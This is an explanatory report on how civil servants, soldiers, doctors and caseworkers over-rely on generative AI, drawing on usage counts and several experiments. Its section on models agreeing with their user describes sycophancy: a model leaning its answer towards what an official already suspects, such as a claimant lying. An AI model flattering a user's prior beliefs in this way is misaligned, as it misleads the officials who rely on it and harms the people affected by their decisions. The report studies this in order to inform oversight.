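# Over-reliance on generative AI in public-sector and defence decisions

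## What counts as over-reliance on generative AI in government?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. The kind most relevant in government offices is the large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Civil servants and military personnel now use them to summarise evidence, draft documents, look up rules and prepare decisions. In the US Defense Department alone, well over a million people have done so.

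Over-reliance means depending on an AI output more than its accuracy and the stakes justify. A clerk who only glances at an AI-drafted parking notice before sending it runs little risk, even if the software errs fairly often. But a doctor who treats a patient based on an AI-written summary, without opening the record, may be relying too much on a system that is almost always right.

The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, explains in its survey of AI in state and local government that language models find patterns in existing text and use them to generate similar new text. They can therefore hallucinate, which means producing plausible but false statements, such as references to sources or events that do not exist. Older government chatbots avoided this by matching keywords in a question to an answer written by a human expert. New York City's generative chatbot composed its own answers.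 When journalists asked it whether an employer could take a cut of a worker's tips, it said yes, although federal labour law forbids this.

Much official use is less visible than a public chatbot. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that American federal agencies list summarisation among the uses in their official AI inventory. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) describes two summarisation tools built during the war by specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the American forces. One summarised State Department cables likely to affect the command's work, for instance on access to bases and airspace. The other gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four to five people hours. This account rests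 on a single official's interview with the trade outlet DefenseScoop, which reported no independent check of the time saved.

Both uses are forms of decision support. A decision-support system is software that gives assessments or recommendations which a person may accept or reject, and it need not be generative. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote out their decision trees by hand. Modern military versions may use image recognition to find vehicles in satellite pictures, or facial recognition to identify a person. Language models are a recent addition, which vendors advertise for writing briefings and draft reports.

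Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not automatically apply to another. This matters for research on over-reliance because much of the experimental work used older or simulated aids. When an image classifier labels a shape as a truck, an analyst can check that one answer against the picture. An AI-generated two-page summary makes dozens of claims and also leaves things out, and the reader cannot see what is missing without going back to the sources.

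### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

The US Army's chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, answers recruiters' questions from curated, approved guidance. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a recruiter can ask it which waiver an applicant needs. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the recruiter follows it.

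| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use: the applicant gets the proper waiver | Under-reliance: the recruiter discards a good answer. A pattern of this is algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission or omission. A pattern of this, against available evidence, is automation bias | Successful override: the recruiter spots the mistake |

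An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when the recruiter files the wrong waiver because the chatbot named it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the applicant needs two waivers, the chatbot mentions only one, and the recruiter does not check for others. Omissions may be harder to find in generated summaries, since nothing false appears on the page.

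Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated outputs and discount evidence against them. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject AI advice even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. A single outcome proves neither. Suppose a recruiter's chatbot names the right waiver 95 times in 100, while the recruiter alone would manage 80. Following every answer would lead to five errors, compared with 20 if the recruiter ignored the chatbot. Those five errors would be evidence of automation bias if the recruiter had the manual open and it contradicted the chatbot, but not if the recruiter had no way to tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

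Calibrated reliance, trusting a system as much as its accuracy on the task warrants, therefore has no cell of its own in the table. It shows only over many cases, in how well a person sorts good advice from bad. An experiment that gives its subjects only wrong advice can detect over-reliance but not aversion, and readers cannot tell good judgement from blind trust if a study reports only how often people agreed with the machine. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes, including stereotypes. It can lead the same official to accept a wrong answer about one applicant and reject a right one about the next.

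There is now little doubt that people over-trust generative AI at least some of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that evidence of automation bias in tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It adds that hallucinations can introduce subtle errors into generated content. How large the effect is among officials and whether it outweighs aversion to AI are separate questions.

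### Three ways an institution takes on risk

The table describes one person and one piece of advice. A ministry or a headquarters can also act on bad output even when no one in it is thinking in a biased way. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

The simplest route is that a person accepts a wrong output. Only this route can be automation bias in the strict sense, and only if the person had some means of seeing the error. Training, warnings and better displays of uncertainty are all meant to stop people from accepting wrong outputs.

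In other cases, managers design a process assuming that human review will catch errors. Human review means that a person must examine an AI output before anyone acts on it; officials often call this keeping a human in the loop. An agency may write the requirement into its procedures, count it as a safeguard and raise its caseload accordingly, without measuring how many errors reviewers find. The fault then lies in the process design rather than with the reviewers, who may each do a reasonable job in the five minutes allowed. Transportation Command's 15-second summary shows how the problem could arise, though nothing in the account suggests that it did. People who spend hours compiling a picture of the day's movements read the underlying data as they go. When a tool does the compiling, that reading no longer happens unless someone is assigned to do it.

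Leaders may also deploy a system that they know has not been tested enough. This choice may even be defensible if the existing method is slow or poor. Bengio and colleagues observe that incentives for organisations and governments to deploy quickly can limit the opportunities to evaluate effects and put safeguards in place. One such incentive is competitive adoption pressure, the pressure to deploy sooner because a rival state, force, agency or firm may do so first. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release. This deadline limits how much testing the department can do first, though it does not prove that any particular model was fielded untested.

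Institutional risk acceptance is an organisation's decision to use a system despite known or untested chances of harm. The decision can be explicit, as when leaders approve a hurried deployment, or made by default, as when managers trust a review step whose effectiveness no one has measured. Teaching individual officials to be more sceptical will do little to prevent either.

### A worked example: fewer errors, more harm

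In a hypothetical example, an agency uses a language model to produce 1,000 case summaries a month, and 5% of them, or 50, contain an error that matters. Reviewers check a random half of the summaries, which contain 25 of the errors. They catch 60% of those, or 15, and miss the other 35 of the 50.

The agency then buys a better model, and the error rate falls to 2%. Staff notice the improvement and check only a tenth of the output. Later, the agency becomes confident enough in the system to use it for 5,000 summaries a month. Some entries in the table are fractions because they are averages.

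| Invented case | Summaries | Errors produced | Share checked | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1,000 | 50 | 50% | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| Better model, lighter checking | 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 1.2 | 18.8 | 94% |
| Better model, lighter checking, wider use | 5,000 | 100 | 10% | 6 | 94 | 94% |

The number of errors that pass equals the number of summaries, times the error rate, times the share of errors missed, which is one minus the product of the share checked and the share caught. With the better model, the share missed rises from 70% to 94%, yet the total that passes almost halves. As long as the volume stayed at 1,000 summaries, an auditor would be correct to report a collapse in oversight after looking only at the reviewers, or a success after looking only at outcomes.

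The gain disappears once the agency produces more than about 1,860 summaries a month. With the better model and lighter checking, 1.88 errors per hundred summaries get through, down from 3.5, but above that volume the total exceeds the original 35. At 5,000 summaries, 94 errors get through. Even if reviewers read all 5,000 summaries and still caught 60% of the errors, 40 would get through, more than at the start.

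Whether the lighter checking counts as over-reliance depends on how much harm an error could do. A reviewer finds one error for every 33 summaries checked under the first model, and one for every 83 under the second. At ten minutes a check, catching an error takes about five and a half hours with the first model and nearly fourteen with the second. Fourteen hours is too much to spend on catching an error in a routine letter, so the staff were right to check less. But it is worth spending when an error could end a disability payment or send a convoy down a closed road, and lighter checking there is over-reliance.

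For simplicity, the example treats every error as equally harmful and keeps the reviewers' catch rate at 60%. But a better model might remove the trivial mistakes and leave the serious ones, and reviewers who rarely see errors may become worse at spotting them.

### How much governments use these systems

The broadest count of civil use comes from the United States, where federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105% from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%. The rates differ because they start from different totals for 2024. Brookings counts 351 uses with effects on rights or safety as 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, which implies a total of about 2,130, and 3,611 is almost 70% above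 that. The lower rate uses the larger 2024 total and is the safer guide.

Even that rate reflects both real growth and changes in reporting. Agencies describe their own uses, and Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report. NASA alone listed 340 uses, a 330% increase on the year before, according to FedScoop. Not every entry is a working system. Global Government Forum reports that agencies have deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half.

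The headline total combines generative systems, such as chatbots and summarisation tools, with predictive modelling and pattern recognition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined generative uses separately. It identified 12 agencies that had publicly reported such uses in 2023 or 2024 and reviewed the inventories of 11, excluding the Defense Department, which was exempt. The total also misses much everyday use. Under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by OMB, the White House budget office, agencies report common off-the-shelf AI products in consolidated form rather than use by use. An AI office assistant that thousands of staff consult every day may therefore be less visible in the count than a small specialised model.

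Agencies marked 445 of the 3,611 uses as "high-impact", a label for systems whose output serves as the principal basis for a consequential decision. The previous administration's definition also covered systems that significantly influenced an outcome. The narrower wording matters for generated text because a summary can influence a decision without being its formal basis. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests took place.

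Military figures are easier to interpret in one respect, because the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform consists entirely of generative tools. The department opened it in December 2025 to a workforce of about 3 million. It had more than 800,000 users by early January, according to GovCIO Media & Research, and passed one million by February, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million used it nearly every day. He estimated that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the platform opened, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026).

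A day after Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, put the figure at up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A weekly count should not exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform, so at least one figure is imprecise or counts something different. Mazol's is the more cautious. Neither figure shows what users do with the output, and the uses vary widely. The platform began with back-office chores, and by June officials were describing how they used it to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

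All of these counts are American, and they measure access and activity, not how often users checked an answer before acting on it.

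## Why do people accept wrong answers from a language model?

Checking an AI output takes time, so a sensible person does not check every one. A simple rule describes when a self-interested reader will bother. The reader checks when the perceived chance of error, multiplied by the loss that the reader would bear, exceeds the cost of checking:

p × L > c

Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance of error, which may be far from the model's real error rate. L is the reader's own loss if the error gets through, excluding harm to anyone else, and c is the time and effort needed to check the answer.

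Suppose an official receives an AI-written summary of a benefit claim, and comparing it with the file takes 10 minutes. The official thinks that 5% of such summaries contain a serious error, and expects an error found later to require 300 minutes of rework. The expected loss from not checking is 5% of 300, or 15 minutes, so a 10-minute check is worthwhile. Small changes in the official's circumstances reverse that result. All times in the table are in minutes, and all the numbers are invented.

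| Situation | Perceived chance of error | Official's loss | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 300 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| After many correct summaries | 2% | 300 | 6 | 10 | No |
| Deadline approaching | 5% | 300 | 15 | 20 | No |
| Three people share the blame | 5% | 100 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Claimant bears most of the harm | 5% | 60 | 3 | 10 | No |

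Time pressure makes checking harder to justify, because the time it takes displaces work that the official values more highly. Shared responsibility reduces the blame each person expects for an error. If three people sign off on a summary and each expects a third of the blame, all three may skip the check.

In the last row, an error means an hour of correspondence for the official but, say, 50 hours of appeals and lost income for the claimant. Their combined expected loss is 153 minutes, about fifteen times as long as a check takes, yet the official still skips the check. This is over-reliance because the stakes justify checking, even though the official has judged the error rate correctly and shows no bias towards the machine.

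The rule also assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only 60% of errors, the benefit in the starting case drops from 15 minutes to 9, and checking is no longer worth the time in that case either.

Few people do this calculation in practice, but the rule helps to sort the psychological explanations. Most of them concern a reader who underestimates the chance of error or finds checking too much effort.

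### Letting the machine do the thinking

People use mental shortcuts to save effort. One is to trust a machine that is usually right, which is often a good choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the F/A-18's control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can.

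The same habit causes problems when a system is less reliable. *Black Box Warning*, a medical article on language models, describes a study of software that interprets electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted its incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment. Both the flight computer and the heart software are older forms of automation.

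Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the shortcut with a language model, using puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Checking takes seconds, since a ten-cent ball and a $1.10 bat would come to $1.20.

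In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory tried seven puzzles. A comparison group of 121 worked without AI. The other 238 could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available, its answer right | 71.0% |
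| AI available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the AI chat on just over half the puzzles. When they opened it and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it.

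The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, so the figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage. Right answers helped more than wrong ones hurt, so people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time did slightly better overall than people with none, averaging about 51% across the two AI conditions. They were poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even when doing so took little effort.

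The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In a further experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), although the rule predicts that people in a hurry will accept more wrong answers. A combined analysis of all three experiments found that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender, but the plausible range ran from almost no change to a tenfold rise.

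Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Because they received both money and feedback, it is unclear which mattered more. Even this group solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

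### When an answer is already on the screen

Language models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. This probably makes readers think errors are less likely. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that the studies it identified had not tested directly.

People may also anchor on the first draft they see and stay close to it. An official who edits an AI-drafted briefing starts from its choice of facts and its conclusion, and may correct the wording without asking whether a different conclusion would fit better.

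The nearest evidence comes from five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

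In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it. Among people with no money at stake, those without AI declined 35% of the questions, while those who saw the AI answer declined 1%. The share of correct answers was 27% without AI and 7% with it. So the AI answers must have led some people to give up an answer they would otherwise have got right, as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

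This is consistent with anchoring but does not prove it. The participants did not first write down their own answers, and a one-line reply about a film is very different from a draft policy paper. Marcoccia and colleagues list several explanations that they could not separate: people may trust the AI, feel that an available answer makes it easier to commit themselves, or mistake fluency for knowledge.

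Money made people only slightly more careful. In an experiment with 843 people, those who could consult the AI got 11% of the questions right with no money at stake and 16% when every question came with a reminder of the payment. They declined to answer 2% of the questions with no money at stake and 8% with the reminders.

In an earlier experiment with 812 people, the remaining trust cost participants money. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining. With AI available, they got 17% of questions right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong, for an average loss of 6.4 cents per question. Without AI, they got 33% right and declined 21%, for an average loss of 1.3 cents. Both groups would have done better on average by declining all six questions.

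The checking rule can explain this only if people badly misjudged the chance of error. Their confidence ratings suggest they did. With money at stake, average confidence was 73.5 out of 100 for people who could consult the AI and 37.7 for those who could not.

Step 3.5 Flash gave unusually bad advice on these questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The results show how people treat bad advice, but not how often a current model would give it.

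### The cost of checking

An ordinary search engine may show several sources that disagree, whereas a language model usually returns a single answer. Marcoccia and colleagues observe that this removes the friction that might make someone pause. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of search in online experiments and found that people using a language model finished their tasks faster. To check the model's answer, they would have had to do some of the searching it had saved them.

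According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, users become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify. This finding concerns diagnostic algorithms in general, not language models specifically, but it is directly relevant to long AI-written summaries.

### Trust after a run of correct answers

Each correct answer gives a user reason to expect the next one to be right. That expectation is reasonable if the next task resembles the last. But Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", because the systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A model that has summarised twenty complicated reports well may still make an elementary mistake in the next.

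Misplaced trust in AI can sharply reduce people's accuracy, although the evidence here comes from a simulated system that was not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

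All the radiologists began with the same run of correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show that the run caused the later mistakes. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, cites a study that provides evidence against that explanation. The study varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions, and the order made no difference to whether they accepted later ones. This study did not involve language models either.

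People's reliance on a system may depend on the form of its help as well as its track record. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on the system then missed even obvious errors. The same could happen in an office where staff use the same assistant every day. The 2026 article supports the idea that direct answers weaken later scrutiny, but it gives no sample size or effect size, so it cannot support an estimate of how much. It also does not say whether the chatbot was generative.

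MIT News reports that, in research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, language models that gave direct answers were more likely to foster reliance, while guided questions were associated with better detection of false news later, when people worked alone.

### Models that agree with their user

Language models also tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose an official suspects that a claimant is lying and asks a model whether the file supports this. If the answer leans towards yes, the official seems to have two judgements that agree, although the second partly copies the first. The official then thinks an error is less likely. Selective adherence also makes the answer easier to accept, because it matches what the official already suspected.

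Sycophancy was rarely a problem with older decision aids. Software that classifies a mammogram, for example, has no information about what the radiologist hopes to find. But the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues cannot show how much sycophancy adds to over-reliance, because the researchers controlled which answers people received. Their participants followed wrong advice that was not tailored to please them.

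### Doctors trained to question AI

Experiments with puzzles and film trivia don't show whether professional knowledge protects people from accepting wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

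Half the doctors received the six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. Bad advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had received 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

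The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. A doctor who spots a wrong recommendation and solves the case alone may still score lower than a doctor who received a correct one, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from accepting bad advice. Shaw and Nave's design is stronger on this point because it includes people who had no chatbot.

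The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists long shifts and diffusion of responsibility among the possible causes of automation bias, but the trial measured diagnostic scores rather than these causes. Older research offers some support for the role of responsibility. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that people relied less on automated aids when they were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions.

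### Feeling careful and being careful

People are poor judges of how well they are using AI. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and their colleagues at MIT found a similar gap with language models that help people identify fake news. The MIT Media Lab reports that participants were 15% worse at the task without AI after using the models than before, yet about a quarter felt they had improved.

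Surveys are weak evidence about over-reliance because they record how carefully staff believe they check AI outputs, which may differ from what they do. To measure actual checking, an agency would have to record what staff open and correct, or plant errors and count how many they catch.

The experiments have a related gap, because a person's answer does not show how hard they thought about it. Shaw and Nave treat following a wrong answer as surrender, but someone may have thought hard and still been persuaded. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked for a better one elsewhere.

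### How far this applies to public officials

These experiments support Bengio and colleagues' judgement that people show automation bias when they use generative AI. The size of the effect is much less certain and varies with the task, the form of the advice and what people stand to lose. An official who drafts a letter, reviews a fraud alert and reads an intelligence summary on the same day may rely on AI too much for one of these tasks and too little for another.

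Most participants in the experiments had no special knowledge of the subject they were asked about. Officials often know the rules and may know the case, which should help them notice errors. Some also have heavier caseloads than any laboratory volunteer, and work with colleagues who may be checking the same document. The experiments cannot show which of these differences matters most.

The advice was also wrong far more often than an agency would knowingly accept. About half of it was wrong in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and in the altered medical recommendations, and nearly all of it in the film questions. If only 2% of an assistant's summaries contain a serious error, an official may go weeks without seeing one. Someone who accepts wrong answers in a short experiment might learn to distrust a system that often fails, but would have far fewer chances to learn this from a system that rarely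 fails.

Participants' wrong answers harmed nobody else, because the medical cases were fictitious and the payments affected only the participants. The experiments therefore did not test the last row of the checking table, in which a claimant bears most of the harm. An official's sense of duty might or might not make up for having no personal loss at stake.

The puzzle and film experiments measured only errors of commission, so they do not show how often an official would notice that an AI-written summary had left something out.

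## Do civil servants defer to AI advice?

Officials sometimes follow wrong advice from lawyers, doctors and senior colleagues, so an official who accepts a wrong AI recommendation may accept recommendations in general. To show that officials defer to AI in particular, researchers have to give two groups the same advice, one from an AI and the other from a person, and compare how often each group follows it.

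Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands comparing advice from a predictive algorithm with advice from a human, and found no sign that people followed the algorithm more. The algorithm produced forecasts rather than text. Few experiments have yet given language models to public employees, and most of those compare staff who have the tool with staff who have no adviser.

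### The same prediction from an algorithm or an expert

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants also saw conflicting information from other sources, which the researchers call warning signals. Automation bias would lead people to ignore these signals more often when they believed an algorithm had made the prediction.

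| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Selective adherence? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes, with both kinds of advice |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the experiment with 904 people, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong when the advice came from the expert as when it came from the algorithm.

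Selective adherence can make a fair algorithm produce unfair results. Suppose an algorithm wrongly gives low scores to 10 majority and 10 minority teachers. If a school board overrides six of the wrong scores for the majority teachers but only three for the minority teachers, four majority and seven minority teachers lose their jobs. An audit of the algorithm alone would find no sign of discrimination, because the number of errors is the same in each group.

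The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm led to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to bias. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in training or outlook, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

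The lack of a difference between algorithm and expert also does not show that participants judged either one well, because they may have trusted both too much. The decision about a teacher was hypothetical and carried none of the pressure of a full caseload.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined staff at an American child-maltreatment hotline who used a predictive risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. When the tool displayed a wrong score, as it sometimes did, staff were less likely to follow its recommendation, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice that a score looked odd.

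### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment with a language model. The participants were 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, recruited between May and July 2025, who worked for non-profit organisations, not for the government. They help people apply for SNAP, the American food assistance programme once called food stamps, but do not decide the applications.

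Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The researchers based the questions partly on errors that government auditors had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot suggestion for each one. The researchers had chosen these suggestions in advance so that the chatbot was right anywhere from 53% to 100% of the time.

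Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots (53–73% right) scored 57%, and those with the most accurate (96–100% right) scored 76%. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, but caseworkers with the most accurate ones still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, although they could have got nearly all of them right by copying the chatbot's suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

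The averages don't show how much harm a wrong suggestion did. The next table covers the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Questions | Right with no chatbot | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
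| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

If a chatbot is right a share *a* of the time, caseworkers' expected accuracy is

a × (accuracy after a correct suggestion) + (1 − a) × (accuracy after a wrong one)

On hard questions, a chatbot that is right only one time in five would still make caseworkers more accurate, because they rarely know the answer themselves, but on easy questions, even one that is right three times in four would make them less accurate. The figure for easy questions is rough because it is based on only four questions.

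An agency's own eligibility staff know SNAP better than these caseworkers do, so they would find more of the questions easy. They would therefore gain less from a chatbot, and lose more if they followed it as readily as these caseworkers did. They might override it more often, but the experiment did not test that.

The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, close to zero. They said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their rate of agreement did not change significantly with its quality.

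Over-reliance and under-reliance therefore had the same cause in this experiment. People who follow most suggestions but cannot tell which are right will accept many wrong ones and reject some right ones. When the chatbot's suggestion was correct, caseworkers still got 27% of questions wrong, which on a multiple-choice test means they rejected the suggestion. How often they followed wrong suggestions is harder to work out, because some may have rejected the chatbot's answer and chosen another wrong one.

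Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use Google or other outside help, so the experiment tested whether caseworkers could recognise a mistake from memory. Caseworkers who can consult the policy manual might do better. In addition, 37% of participants failed a demanding check of whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers kept them in the main results because distraction is part of the job, and excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

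At work, staff can also stop using the chatbot. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a randomised trial and a 14-week live pilot of what appears to be the same Los Angeles project, and reports that use tended to decline during the pilot. Low use protects clients from wrong suggestions, but it also means they miss out on correct ones in difficult cases.

### Adjudicators, judges and bank staff

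In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked directly with the Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims and built a tool for them. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official must ask one or both of them further questions. Many officials keep their own standard questions in a spreadsheet and edit them for each claim.

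The tool used language models for part of this work. One component read the claim and suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. The official chose among them, and another component drafted questions, which the official could edit or delete. In a randomised trial on real past claims, quality assurance staff graded questions written by the model alone, by officials using the tool and by officials working unaided.

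Officials rated the tool highly, and its questions were better than those in the historical records. But in the trial, officials who used it did no better and worked no faster than the unaided group. The tool may have made their work more consistent across officials. An agency relying on satisfaction ratings and a before-and-after comparison would have concluded that the tool worked. The unaided officials presumably also did better in the trial than in the historical records, perhaps because they had more time or knew someone would grade them.

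This trial measured the quality of the work, so it gives only indirect evidence about deference. The most likely error in a list of questions is an omission. Officials who start from a drafted list might miss a question they would have thought of alone. If that happened, it did not happen often enough to make their work worse overall than the unaided group's.

In the largest trial, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash tested a language model with judges in the trial courts of Pakistan, whose judiciary had 2.26 million pending cases at the end of 2024. The trial covered 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Only about a quarter of the judges in the trial had used a language model before.

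*Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that JudgeGPT raised judges' productivity by 6.3%. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the gain modest but credible. The gain doesn't show whether the judges deferred too much, because a judge who accepted the model's answers without checking them would also get through more work. Mehmood found that the judges were more optimistic about the technology than the researchers were, which is a reason to measure how many errors the judges catch.

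A tool can make checking easier by showing where each claim comes from. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool designed for courts deciding debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. It compares each case with the legal requirements and cites the documents behind its recommendations. For requirements that involve long document searches, it reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%.

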